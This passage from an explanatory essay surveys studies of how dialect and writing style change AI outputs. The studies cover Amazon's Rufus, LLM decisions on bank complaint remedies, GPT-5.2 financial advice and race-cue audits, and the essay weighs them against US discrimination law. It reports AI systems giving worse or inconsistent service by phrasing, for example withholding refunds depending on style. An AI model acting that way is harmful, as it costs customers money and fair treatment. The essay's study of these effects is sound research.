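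Raising a prompt by one level in one of these respects improved the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points, while using a model ten times larger improved it by about 0.21 points. Going from the worst level to the best in a single respect would therefore improve the reply by roughly 0.12 to 0.42 points. The upper end of that range is about twice the gain from the larger model.

Content had one of the strongest effects, but it is not purely a matter of language. The instructions for the lowest level asked for vague or off-topic ideas, and a vague request will get a worse answer from anyone. Mechanics also mattered, which fits the effect of typos on Rufus. Grammar mattered less, and in a second comparison of prompts with similar meanings, better grammar went with slightly worse replies. The immigrant who wrote "I want know how can apply for refinance of car" might therefore lose little because of her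 grammar alone. The ratings are only a rough guide, since the model's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with human raters' scores.

### When a worse answer is a legal injury

A shopper who asks "This jacket machine washable?" and gets links to other jackets has received bad service but probably has no federal claim. The 1964 law on public accommodations covers hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment, but not most shops. The main federal protection against race discrimination in ordinary shopping is section 1981 of Title 42 of the US Code, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866. It gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". Since 1991, the section has expressly covered a contract's benefits, terms and conditions.

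The Supreme Court held in *General Building Contractors Association v. Pennsylvania* (1982) that Section 1981 requires intentional discrimination. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), it added that the plaintiff must show she would not have suffered the loss but for her race. The discrimination must also have impaired an existing or proposed contract. Appeals courts have applied this contract requirement strictly to shops. In *Gregory v. Dillard's* (2009), the Eighth Circuit held that a department store's discriminatory surveillance of Black shoppers was not enough without interference in an attempt to buy something.

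Rufus did not stop anyone from buying the jacket, and the shopper could read the washing instructions on the page or ask again. Her claim would be stronger if Rufus had refused to process her order or quoted her a higher price, but she would still have to prove intent.

The audit gives her mixed evidence on that point. Rufus did worse with AAE than with SAE, but not significantly worse with Appalachian English, whose speakers are mostly white. This seems to rule out a general problem with non-standard grammar. But Amazon could attribute the difference to the missing "is", which is uncommon in Appalachian English, rather than to race. An SAE speaker who typed "jacket machine washable?" in a hurry might well have got the same useless search results.

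Amazon's knowledge of the problem after the audit would not by itself prove intentional discrimination either. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court distinguished acting "because of" a harmful effect on a group from acting "in spite of" it. A company that knowingly leaves a flaw in place may be acting only "in spite of" its effect.

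### If the same assistant explained loans

Suppose a lender used an assistant with the same flaw. A borrower opens the page for a low-rate loan and asks, "This loan open to people with bad credit?" The assistant shows her other loans, some of them more expensive, without answering her question. The flaw is an annoyance to someone shopping for a jacket, but it could steer this borrower into a worse loan.

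Section 1981 would still apply, because a loan is a contract. ECOA would add wider protection, because it covers every aspect of a credit transaction. Regulation B's examples include information requirements, credit terms and collection. Unlike section 1981, ECOA also prohibits discrimination based on national origin, sex and age.

The borrower still has to count as an applicant. Regulation B's definition includes people who have already received credit from the lender, so a customer asking about refinancing is covered if that lender made her existing loan. Some trial courts, however, have read the Act more narrowly. A new customer who only asks a question would probably have to rely on the narrowed rule against discouraging applicants.

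The assistant could also turn her question into an application, even if the lender didn't intend it. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, this happens when a lender evaluates a person's information, decides to decline the request and tells her so. An assistant that replies "You wouldn't qualify with a score of 580" may have done this. If so, the lender would have to notify her of the decision and either give the reasons or explain how to get them. A shopping assistant that misjudges a customer's needs doesn't create this duty.

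Intent is still a problem for claims under ECOA because Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact. A lender accused of disparate treatment could give the same answer as Amazon, that the software mistook a question for a search. That defence would be most believable when the lender first learned of the fault. Harvey and colleagues suggest that training Rufus to handle common features such as the missing "is" could greatly improve its service. If a lender knew this and had a similar fix available but refused to make it, a judge could reasonably ask why.

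## Remedies for bank complaints rewritten in 36 styles

A customer who complains to a bank about a wrongly charged fee usually wants a refund, so a wrong decision by complaint software can cost her more than a failed product search. She also describes the problem at length in her own words, which gives her style more room to affect the decision. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) measured how much the remedy changes when a complaint is rewritten in another style but the facts are meant to stay the same. The complaints came from a CFPB database of disputes with financial companies, where customers can agree to publish their descriptions of what happened.

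### One complaint, 36 versions

Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles. Each style combined an age (young or old), a place (urban, suburban or rural), a level of education (high school or college) and one of three levels of social status. The models were told to write as a person with those traits naturally would and to keep every fact, amount, date and request.

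Three systems then chose among no action, a non-monetary remedy such as correcting the customer's records, and money. Two were the same GPT models, each judging only its own rewrites. The third, TypeSafe's product Jev, gives a probability for each option instead of a single answer. To compare Jev with a GPT model, Priest treated Jev as awarding money in the same number of complaints as that model, selecting the complaints where Jev gave money the highest probability.

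According to the prompt, banks pay in about 3% of cases, yet GPT-4o-mini awarded money for 8.6% of the texts and GPT-5-mini for 11.4%. The study can show that a decision changed but not which decision was right, because nobody knows which complaints deserved money.

Priest first explored the results for 2,000 complaints, then fixed the hypotheses in writing and tested them once on 1,000 new complaints, the held-out panel. Enough comparisons in one dataset will produce a few gaps by chance, but those gaps rarely reappear in new data.

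### Small gaps between groups

Complaints rewritten in older, college-educated or higher-status styles got slightly more generous remedies. Place made no detectable difference. On the held-out panel, the largest group gap in monetary remedies was 0.47 percentage points, from GPT-4o-mini, which gave payments for roughly 8.9% of college-style texts and 8.4% of high-school-style texts.

Across all 3,000 complaints, the gap was larger, with GPT-4o-mini paying complaints written in high-status styles 0.84 percentage points more often than those in low-status styles. The adverse impact ratio was 0.917, above the 0.8 threshold that US employment regulators use as a rough screen. Priest calculated the pooled gap after seeing the results, and two-thirds of the data came from the exploratory complaints. No gap on the held-out panel exceeded 0.47 points, so the status gap in the exploratory complaints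 must have been at least one point and shrank by at least half on new data. A real gap probably exists, but its size is uncertain.

*The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (Haendler and Heimer, 2025) analysed nearly two million real complaints and found an average payout of $1,470 when a complaint succeeded. At that rate, even a gap of 0.84 points would cost 100,000 low-status complainants a total of about $1.2 million.

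Small gaps between styles would mean little if the systems barely responded to the text, so Priest had GPT-4o-mini change the facts of 200 complaints while leaving the style alone. One edit added a documented bank error that cost the customer a specific sum, and another made the problem the customer's own fault. GPT-4o-mini's payment rate differed by 91.5 percentage points between the two versions. On the three-step remedy scale, the effect of the facts was 49 times the largest style gap for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini.

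Those ratios may understate how much style matters, because the edits supplied the fact that settles a complaint. A third edit, which multiplied every dollar amount by ten, is a more modest comparison. It raised the GPT models' payment rates by 6 to 12 points, still far more than any style gap.

Priest also examined which features of the writing were associated with the gaps. Jev scored every text for delivery (such as vocabulary, grammar and politeness), structure (such as chronology and the quality of the argument) and content (such as evidence and the harm described). Delivery accounted for 0.014 of GPT-4o-mini's education gap of 0.032 steps, structure for 0.010 and content for 0.002. The status gap had a similar pattern. These are statistical associations, and features such as vocabulary and grammar vary together, so the analysis can't identify which feature affected the decisions.

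A bank could defend the part of each gap linked to structure, about a third, because staff can more easily check a complaint that describes events in order and gives reasons. The part linked to delivery is harder to defend, because a customer's grammar and politeness have no bearing on whether the bank overcharged her.

### Different decisions on the same complaint

Remedies differed much more between versions of the same complaint than between groups, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the group comparisons. The table shows how often a monetary remedy depended on the version of the complaint.

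| System | Texts awarded money | Two versions got different monetary decisions | Complaints with money in some styles but not others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | Set to match either GPT model | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

The figures in the third column are low mainly because most complaints got no money in any style. The risk was greater for people who did get money. If 3.8% of pairs differ, then in 1.9% of pairs the first version gets money and the second doesn't. Since 8.6% of versions get money, a complaint that got money in one style would have lost it in about 22% of the other styles. The same calculation gives 28% for GPT-5-mini.

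These decisions were still far from random. If GPT-4o-mini had awarded the same number of payments at random, it would have made different decisions on two versions of the same complaint about 16% of the time.

Some of the instability did not come from wording. When GPT-4o-mini was given the same texts again on a later day, 2.8% of its decisions changed from one of the three remedies to another. GPT-5-mini was not retested, and its higher rate of changed decisions may include more of this variation.

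Altered facts are another possible cause, because the rewriting models didn't always follow their instructions. Priest had two other models compare rewrites of 40 complaints with the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 found a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of rewrites, and GPT-5.2 found one in 11.7%. They agreed little better than chance on which rewrites had such changes, so the true rate is unclear. But when Priest excluded every rewrite that either model had flagged or whose dollar amounts didn't match, GPT-4o-mini's instability on these complaints fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%. Accidental changes of fact seem to explain little of the instability.

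### Telling a style effect from noise

Priest used Jev's probabilities to compare sources of variation, measuring how many percentage points moved between the three remedies after each kind of change. For example, if the probabilities go from 70%, 25% and 5% to 65%, 30% and 5%, five points have moved.

| Change | Average movement |
|---|---|
| Same text, scored again | 2.1 points |
| Same text, with the three options in reverse order | 5.8 points |
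| Another model's rewrite in the same style | 9.1 points |
| Another model's rewrite in a different style | 9.2 points |

Changing the supposed writer added almost nothing to the effect of rewording the complaint. In a fuller breakdown of the variation between versions of a complaint, Priest attributed about 1.6% to style effects that appeared with both rewriting models, 47% to the choice of rewriting model and 12% to option order and repeated scoring. The remaining 39% probably comes mostly from the wording of individual rewrites. It could also include style effects that appeared with only one model, so style may account for more than 1.6%.

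Studies that don't measure how much ordinary rewording changes a model's answers can mistake this noise for bias. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. The model changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence, a difference that was not statistically significant.

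In a medical triage test, a small Llama model changed more of its answers when the paraphrase altered more of the text. On one question, the rate rose from 6% to 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each edit they tested with a paraphrase of matching size. They then re-examined a study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on triage decisions, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. All five involved expressive language, such as exclamations and "really", on the smaller of two models.

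This doesn't prove that the other effects were absent. The triage test had only 100 cases, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes a real effect harder to detect. A count of changed answers also doesn't show their direction. Yang and colleagues measured direction in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, and found that making the person female lowered the odds that a model would choose "professor" by about 40%. This change rarely altered the final answer, because the model usually gave one profession a much higher probability than the other.

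The same distinction applies to the dialect experiments on tweets. Random sensitivity to wording would tend to cancel out in an average over 2,000 pairs, so it can't easily explain why models rated writers of African American English (AAE) lower. The extra formality of the Standard American English versions could still contribute to the difference, because it pushes every pair in the same direction.

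Researchers can also introduce noise when they use a model to grade answers. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports how typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation affected four AI judges checking texts for bias. In all 25 conditions, the judges, taken together, switched from finding no bias to finding some more often than the reverse. The study doesn't establish which verdicts were correct, so the noise may sometimes have exposed bias that a judge had missed. Still, an auditor who uses a model to grade chatbot replies should check some of the grades by hand.

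### Style gaps without a group label

GPT-4o-mini labelled 96% of the rewritten complaints "young", although half were in an older style, and 92% "college", although half were in a high-school style. Its decisions still varied with style. The education label can't have caused its education gap, because nearly every text had the same one.

A system can evidently disadvantage a group without identifying it. If it reacts to blunt phrasing or weak grammar, it will give worse results to whichever group writes that way more often. Amazon's shopping assistant did something similar when it treated a question without "is" as a product search.

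Such labels would be useful evidence for a lender accused of disparate treatment. It could argue that its system classified almost everybody as young and so can't have treated anyone differently because of age. The labels would then have the opposite effect to the handwritten note in Rhonda Mayse's case.

The labels are not conclusive, however, because a model's answer to a direct question can be a poor guide to what influences its other output, as Hofmann and colleagues found when they compared open and covert stereotypes. GPT-4o-mini may have answered "young" by default even though other associations with age influenced its decisions.

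Priest found that GPT-4o-mini's education gap was larger, 0.053 steps compared with 0.009, in texts where Jev could recognise the intended level of education. GPT-4o-mini's decisions might depend on identifying the group, but a system that reacted only to vocabulary and grammar would produce the same pattern, because these are also more distinctive in texts with a recognisable style. Jev's recognition of the education level also doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini recognised it.

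If the model infers a protected trait and acts on it, a plaintiff can argue that it used style as a proxy for that trait. But if it reacts only to the wording, the claim looks like disparate impact, which Regulation B no longer recognises. Proof that the model never identified anyone's group could therefore help the lender in court, even if members of a protected group still lost money.

Age is also the only one of Priest's four traits that ECOA lists, and the evidence of an age gap in GPT-4o-mini is weak. On 500 of the held-out complaints, the gap was 0.014 steps in favour of older styles and could have been due to chance. The model's education and status gaps were clearer, but a plaintiff would have to link those traits to race or another trait that ECOA lists.

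The study included no racial dialect, so it can't show how a customer who writes in AAE would fare. It also did not vary gender or use texts by people writing in English as a second language. Two small models rewrote the complaints to imitate how an old or poor person writes, and real people's writing may differ less, or in other ways. A lender using a larger model would need to run its own test.

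### Rewriting every complaint in one style

Since the gaps were linked mainly to delivery, Priest tried removing differences in delivery before the decision. GPT-4o-mini rewrote all 36 versions of 500 complaints in plain, neutral, polite English, with events in chronological order, and then judged the rewritten complaints.

| GPT-4o-mini's gap | Measure | Original style | One standard style | Reduction |
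|---|---|---|---|---|
| College compared with high school | Steps on the remedy scale | 0.031 | 0.002 | 94% |
| College compared with high school | Monetary remedies | 0.63 points | 0.14 points | 78% |
| High compared with low status | Steps on the remedy scale | 0.024 | 0.003 | 87% |
| High compared with low status | Monetary remedies | 0.80 points | 0.42 points | 48% |

The 94% and 87% cuts come from the scale that includes non-monetary remedies. The gaps in money shrank by less, and about half the gap for social status remained, although what remained could be due to chance. A repeat on 100 complaints, with all decisions made on the same day, was too small to confirm the improvement.

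The same standardisation reversed two of Jev's gaps. Complaints in older styles scored 0.015 steps higher than those in young styles before standardisation and 0.012 lower after it. The education gap changed from 0.008 in favour of college styles to 0.007 against them. The standardising model left some traces of the original writer, especially in vocabulary. A lender that adopted this remedy without testing it could turn a slight advantage for older customers into a slight disadvantage, from which ECOA protects older borrowers.

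Standardisation had little or no effect on instability, perhaps because a standardised complaint is just another paraphrase. Priest also tried taking a majority vote across three standard styles, which required three rewrites and three decisions for each complaint. For GPT-4o-mini, that lowered the rate of different monetary decisions only from 4.1% to 3.6%, a change that could be due to chance.

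The systems remained about as sensitive to the facts as before, but at least one of the two checking models flagged a material change of fact in 6.5% of the standardised texts. The texts also became less emotional, which could hide signs of a customer's distress. Priest recommends giving the standardised text only to the automated system and keeping the original for the record and for human reviewers.

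### Polished complaints and human staff

Customers can also standardise their own complaints by asking a chatbot to improve them. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, studied 1.1 million complaints in the same CFPB database. By March 2024, about 10% of complaints were probably written with AI. Companies offered some relief for 49.3% of these complaints, compared with 39.9% of those probably written without AI.

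People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the researchers also compared areas with different levels of internet access and different shares of residents who speak another language at home. They estimated from this comparison that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. The estimate is valid only if internet access and home language affect relief solely through the use of AI. Neither predicted relief before ChatGPT appeared, which supports that assumption but doesn't prove it.

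Shin and colleagues then asked 1,010 people in three experiments to act as complaint handlers. Participants in the last two experiments had worked in finance. ChatGPT had edited some of the complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. Participants rated their willingness to pay compensation from 1 to 7. The edited complaints scored about 0.3 points higher than the originals in the first two experiments and 0.17 points higher in the third, where both versions were the same length.

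Human handlers therefore also seem to respond to polished writing. Priest's fact check is a reason for caution here too, because some of ChatGPT's edits may have strengthened a complaint's claim as well as its style. The 6.9-point effect can't be compared directly with the half-point gaps in Priest's study, because it includes non-monetary relief and measures the benefit of AI assistance, not a difference between social groups.

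Real differences between groups can be much larger than the style gaps. *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance* (Haendler and Heimer, 2021) found that complaints from low-income and African American zip codes were 30% less likely to bring financial restitution. Haendler and Heimer's 2025 study found that customers with higher incomes and more education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund, allege fraud and attach documents.

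Priest's experiment held all of this constant to isolate the effect of style. A system could therefore treat every writing style equally and still pay poorer customers less often because they ask for less. A bank can reasonably give weight to documents, but it has less excuse for giving weight to an explicit request for a refund. If it took money by mistake, it owes the customer a refund whether or not she asks for one.

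### Is an inconsistent decision a wrong in itself?

Priest cites *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) for the view that arbitrariness at scale has moral weight of its own. Creel and Hellman's argument is narrower, and they deny that an arbitrary decision by a single lender normally wrongs the applicant.

They conclude that "arbitrary" best describes a rule that serves the lender's own aims badly, for instance by rejecting people who would have repaid. A rejected applicant would then have to argue that the lender owed her a duty to pursue its own profits more efficiently, and it is hard to see why it would. An appeal to treating like cases alike has the same problem, because two applicants are alike only in relation to some purpose, such as finding people who will repay. The complaint is again that the lender's tool serves its purpose badly.

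The moral problem arises when many lenders use the same tool, or tools trained on the same data, and all reject the same person. Exclusion from most of the credit market does serious harm, and an arbitrary rule can't justify it. Creel and Hellman conclude that the systematic exclusion is wrong, and they propose adding randomness as a remedy. If one model wrongly rejects Juan and an equally accurate one wrongly rejects Alice, a lender can choose between the models at random for each decision, so that neither applicant is always rejected.

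By this reasoning, unstable lending decisions may be less harmful than a consistent mistake, because a borrower whose wording fails with one lender can try another. Trying another lender doesn't help if every system misjudges the borrower in the same way.

Complaints are different because a refund for a bank's mistake is not an opportunity the bank may hand out as it likes, and the customer can't take the complaint to a competitor. Creel and Hellman accept that consistency matters where people have other rights, such as a right to rely on a promise. A customer with a valid claim to a refund has such a right, so a system that denies her the refund because of her phrasing wrongs her even if it treats every group equally.

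ECOA, the US credit-discrimination law, doesn't cover inconsistency itself, because it prohibits discrimination only on listed grounds. British rules come closer, because the Financial Conduct Authority's *DISP 1.4 Complaints resolution rules* require firms to assess complaints and any redress "fairly, consistently and promptly". A British bank that used GPT-5-mini as Priest did would have to explain why, for 23% of complaints, writing style decided whether the customer could win money. It might answer that its staff were no more consistent, but it would need to test them to show this.

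## Financial advice in reply to prompts that people wrote themselves

Priest and the auditors of Amazon's assistant kept the request the same and changed its wording. Real customers also choose what to ask and which facts to mention, and those choices can differ between groups. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, had about 1,000 US adults write their own prompts and sent those prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They wanted to know how much of a gap in advice comes from what people write and how much comes from how the model treats them.

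The prompts were about saving and investing, which ECOA does not cover, but the same question arises when a lender's chatbot gives advice about loans.

### A simulated lifetime of advice

Choukhmane and colleagues kept the prompts of 952 people. Each participant described their finances, asked how much to spend over the coming year, and asked how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. Each person's three prompts averaged 97 words in total, and fewer than half of the participants mentioned a dollar amount in any of them.

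To find out what the advice would add up to, the researchers simulated 1,000 people who follow it every year from the age of 22. Each simulated year has five steps:

1. The simulation takes a person's age, income, job status and savings.
2. It draws a prompt by a participant in a similar position and replaces the participant's figures with the simulated person's.
3. GPT-5.2 answers in 200 words or fewer.
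4. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turns the answer into dollar amounts for spending, bonds, diversified stock funds, individual stocks and other risky assets such as crypto.
5. The simulation draws random events, such as a pay rise, a lost job or a fall in the market, which determine where the person starts the next year.

One participant wanted to "go out more and enjoy my life without sacrificing my savings". The simulation assigned this prompt to a 26-year-old earning $68,810. GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund, automatic investing and a separate account for fun. GPT-5 Mini translated this advice into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving, including $12,445 in stock funds.

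### The gaps at age 60

To compare men and women, Choukhmane and colleagues ran the simulation once with only men's prompts and once with only women's, using the same random events both times. They made similar comparisons by financial literacy and by whether people had used AI for financial advice in the previous three months.

| Prompts written by | Compared with | Wealth at age 60 | Average share in stocks | Total saved |
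|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 4.1% lower ($60,000) | 2.94 points lower | Nearly the same |
| People who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong | People who got all five right | 4.1% lower ($46,000) | 1.64 points lower | Higher |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice | People who had | 5.7% lower ($100,000) | Little difference | 4.3% lower |

Advice that leaves people with less wealth is not necessarily worse. Stocks in the simulation earn an average of 6.4 percentage points a year more than bonds, so people who hold fewer stocks usually end up poorer, but they also take less risk. A woman who asks for safe investments and gets them may have what she wanted. People who save less also have more to spend before they turn 60, and GPT-5.2 generally recommended more saving than standard economic theory would.

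The advice also varied a great deal by chance. When the researchers ran the same prompt through the whole process five times, the recommended share in stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, more than twice the gap between men and women. Over a lifetime of advice, this random variation largely cancels out, while a consistent gap accumulates.

### Changing only the gender label

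Men more often wrote about stocks and investment strategies. Women more often mentioned debt and safe options such as certificates of deposit, which are fixed-term savings accounts. GPT-5.2 might have been responding to those subjects or to signs of the writer's gender.

To separate the two, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. They then estimated this equation, simplified here:

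*change in share held in stock funds = a × (a woman wrote the prompt) + b × (the label says "woman") + an adjustment for age, income and job status*

The table gives the change in the recommended share relative to a man's prompt with a man's label. What women write lowered the share by an estimated 0.96 percentage points when the label stayed the same (*a*), and the label lowered it by an estimated 0.54 points when the text stayed the same (*b*). Each estimate has a standard error of 0.15 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either.

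| | Label: "I am a man" | Label: "I am a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| A man wrote the prompt | 0 | −0.54 |
| A woman wrote the prompt | −0.96 | −1.50 |

About two-thirds of the 1.50-point gap therefore came from differences in what men and women wrote, and one-third from different answers to the same prompt. The equation adds these two effects to get the bottom-right figure, so that figure can't be used to tell whether the label matters more when a woman wrote the prompt. For individual stocks, crypto and similar assets, the label made no difference.

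This split does not apply to the $60,000 gap in wealth, which builds up over decades and comes from prompts without added labels, some of which mentioned the writer's gender. Choukhmane and colleagues repeated their basic simulation with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra and got similar advice, but they report the label experiment only for GPT-5.2. They cite Foltyn and Olsson, who found that 33 models recommended an average of 1.8 points less in stocks for women than for men in scenarios written by researchers. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) reports that models often pointed men towards investment education and women towards basic financial literacy.

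### Why the race labels don't settle the question of dialect

Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the experiment with the labels "I am Black", "I am Asian" and "I am White".

| Comparison | Effect of who wrote the prompt | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Black compared with white | +0.66 points | +0.03 points |
| Asian compared with white | −0.65 points | −0.16 points |

The race labels left the advice essentially unchanged. For "I am Black", the margin of error is small enough to rule out an effect as large as that of "I am a woman". The effect of the writer's own race is less certain, because only about 100 participants were Black and 60 were Asian.

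However, a borrower who writes in African American English (AAE) is not explicitly stating her race. Choukhmane and colleagues point out that developers design safeguards to catch explicit statements of race, and that names or dialect might have a different effect. Hofmann and colleagues found that older models responded differently to AAE than to stated race.

The design also cannot isolate any effect of dialect. Participants' prompts kept their own wording, so the equation would include a reaction to AAE in the effect of who wrote the prompt. If GPT-5.2 gave a Black participant more cautious advice because of her grammar, the equation would attribute this to what she wrote, just as if she had asked for safer investments. The positive figure for Black participants does not rule out a penalty for dialect, because differences in subject matter could outweigh it.

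### Different answers and different requests

When a label is the only difference between two requests, as in the label experiment, a different answer resembles disparate treatment. If a lender's chatbot recommended a more expensive loan only when the customer added "I am a woman", the lender could not point to any other difference between the customers. It also could not argue that women tend to prefer less risk, because ECOA does not let a lender judge a woman by the average for her sex.

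In its commentary on Regulation B, the CFPB (2023) gave a similar example of a lender that, when asked about mortgages, tells minority applicants only about subprime and similar products but tells other applicants about a wider range. Like the 1994 policy statement, the commentary did not require conscious intent to discriminate, though a court might require it.

Giving different answers to different requests may just be good service. A customer who asks about fixed-rate loans should be told about them. If women ask about these loans more often, men and women will get different information on average, even though the chatbot would give a man the same answer to the same question. Women who lost money as a result would have to argue disparate impact, which Regulation B no longer recognises. The lender would reply that the chatbot's purpose is to answer customers' questions.

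Dialect doesn't fit neatly into the split that Choukhmane and colleagues used. "How I apply to refinance it?" and "How do I apply to refinance it?" are different prompts but the same request. A legal comparison should hold the facts and the question constant, not the exact text.

Models can also react to things a user wrote that are unrelated to the question. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added questions about salaries, benefits, health, law and politics to the end of real conversations about other things, and had three open-weight models answer them. The recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 depending on the earlier conversation, while the largest significant gap between demographic groups was $571. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographic group did.

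When a model changes its salary recommendation because a user had been chatting about travel, the change is hard to defend as a response to the user's request, but it isn't clearly discrimination either. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that topics were partly proxies for demographic groups, so irrelevant topics could in principle produce a gap between groups. In their data, that gap was small, although the model's answers were very unstable.

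### A fact that nobody asked about

Suppose two borrowers have the same finances, and each earns enough from a weekend job to qualify for refinancing. The first mentions the job to a chatbot because she has applied for loans before and knows that lenders may count the income. The second leaves it out because nobody asked. Because their messages contain different facts, the chatbot sends the first borrower to the application form and tells the second to work on her budget.

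If the chatbot never asks anyone about other income, the lender can say that it answered each borrower based on what she told it. A claim of disparate treatment would probably fail, because anyone else who left out the job would have got the same advice. A claim of disparate impact would need evidence that members of a protected group leave out such facts more often, because inexperience with loans is not itself a prohibited basis.

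The case changes if the chatbot asks customers who write in Standard American English (SAE) about other income but doesn't ask those who write in AAE. The fact is then missing because of the unequal treatment, so the lender can't use its absence as an excuse. In the Federal Register's vacated-judgment example, the lender likewise discussed a bad credit report with only one of the two couples. A test of a chatbot should therefore compare its questions as well as its answers, and both testers should have the same extra facts ready in case it asks.

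The US Securities and Exchange Commission said in 2019 that investment advisers must make a reasonable inquiry into a retail client's finances, experience and goals. Lenders have no such general duty, but there is a good case for asking similar questions whenever a chatbot recommends a loan or discourages someone from applying. Customers who know least about credit are least likely to know which facts matter, and software can ask everyone the same questions at almost no cost.

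Each extra question gives customers a reason to give up, and the law forbids some questions, such as a lender asking about plans to have children, which Regulation B prohibits. The extra information may not change the advice much, either. When Choukhmane and colleagues added the simulated person's age, income, job status and assets to the participants' prompts and asked for figures directly, the average advice was similar.

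A prompt that the researchers wrote themselves worked better, producing advice that kept people's spending steadier after they lost a job. It supplied the same kinds of facts, but also told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser and plan for a whole lifetime. A lender can't expect customers to write such a prompt, but it can put similar guidance in the chatbot's instructions. Choukhmane and colleagues did not test whether this would narrow the gaps between groups. Their simulation also gave GPT-5.2 only one reply each year, so it can't show whether the model would have asked a useful question in a longer conversation.

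### Four signals of the same race

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different signals of a user's race lead to the same findings. The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two smaller models, Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether something was legal. The right answer never depended on race, and the models had to reply with yes, no or a number.

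The researchers signalled race in four ways:

- **Name:** a note before the question gave a first name, such as Tyrone.
- **Stated identity:** a similar note said, for example, that the user was a Black male.
- **Earlier conversation:** the question followed a real conversation between a chatbot and a Black or white user.
- **Dialect:** GPT-5 nano translated the question itself into AAE. A native speaker checked all 546 sentences and phrases from which the prompts were built, and corrected two.

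For each model and subject, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average result for the Black version by the average for the white version, so a ratio of 1 meant no gap. For dialect, they compared the AAE version with the original SAE question, which did not signal race.

In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least two signals showed clear gaps in opposite directions. GPT-5.2's ratios for legal questions, for example, ranged from 0.96 to 1.02. A test using only one signal would have found a gap in the opposite direction from the majority of signals in 32.4% of cases. A test using only dialect would have done so in six of the nine combinations.

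The majority of signals isn't necessarily right, however. Three of the eight signals in that count were different lists of names, which produced almost identical results, so names were counted three times and dialect once. The gaps were also fairly small, with every ratio between 0.92 and 1.08. The study is better evidence that one signal can't replace another than that any particular signal produces the wrong result.

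*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) also found that the choice of signal could change conclusions about bias. The study collected about 10.5 million answers from seven models using six signals, none of which was dialect. Explicit signals tended to produce larger gaps than subtle ones, the opposite of what Hofmann and colleagues found. An auditor therefore can't assume that stating a user's race is the strictest test or the most lenient. The two 2026 studies used some of the same questions, so they are not entirely independent.

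### Does the model need to recognise race?

Tonneau and colleagues also asked each model to guess the user's race from the prompt. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the signal was meant to indicate a Black user.

| Signal | GPT-5.2 | Llama-3.1 8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
| Name, depending on the list | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% | 0% |
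| AAE | 9.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Earlier conversation | 0.2% | 0.1–1.7% | 0% |

GPT-5.2, which gave the financial advice, almost always identified a user as Black when this was stated in the prompt, but did so for fewer than one in ten AAE prompts. Testing with the label "I am Black" is therefore very different from testing with AAE.

OLMo2 never predicted "Black" from AAE, yet it recommended salaries about 8% lower when the question was in AAE. The wording itself may have caused the difference. Across all three models and subjects, answers also varied with readability, a measure based on the length of words and sentences. The AAE prompts scored as easier to read.

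That makes it harder to call dialect a proxy for race in the sense that the model infers the user's race and acts on it, but it does not rule this out. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that a model's guess when asked directly may not reflect what influences its other answers. The experiments with tweets also suggest that a model can associate AAE with old stereotypes of Black people without ever producing the word "Black".

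Dialect can also be a proxy for race in a weaker, statistical sense, because most people who write in AAE are Black. A lower salary recommendation for prompts in AAE therefore mainly affects Black users, whether or not the model recognises their race. That effect alone is unlikely to count as proxy discrimination under Regulation B, whose proxy clause has required intent since the 2026 change.

A borrower who sues would be unwise to rely on the claim that the chatbot identified her as Black, because the lender could ask the model to guess her race and might well get the answer "unknown". Her case would be stronger if she compared the chatbot's answers to the same request in SAE, in AAE and in other kinds of non-standard English. The lender can't rebut evidence about AAE with a test in which users named Tyrone and Scott got equally good advice.

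## Wording and neighbourhood as signals in loan decisions

A lender whose software responds to a customer's wording would have a stronger defence if wording helped predict who repays. Two large studies found that it can, although neither examined dialect.

### Words and typing habits that predict default

Prosper is a US website where people ask members of the public for unsecured loans. In its early years, borrowers could add a description of any length for lenders to read before bidding. For *When Words Sweat*, Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein (2019) collected 122,479 requests from April 2007 to October 2008. They could check repayment only for the 19,446 requests that lenders funded, and 35% of those loans ended in default.

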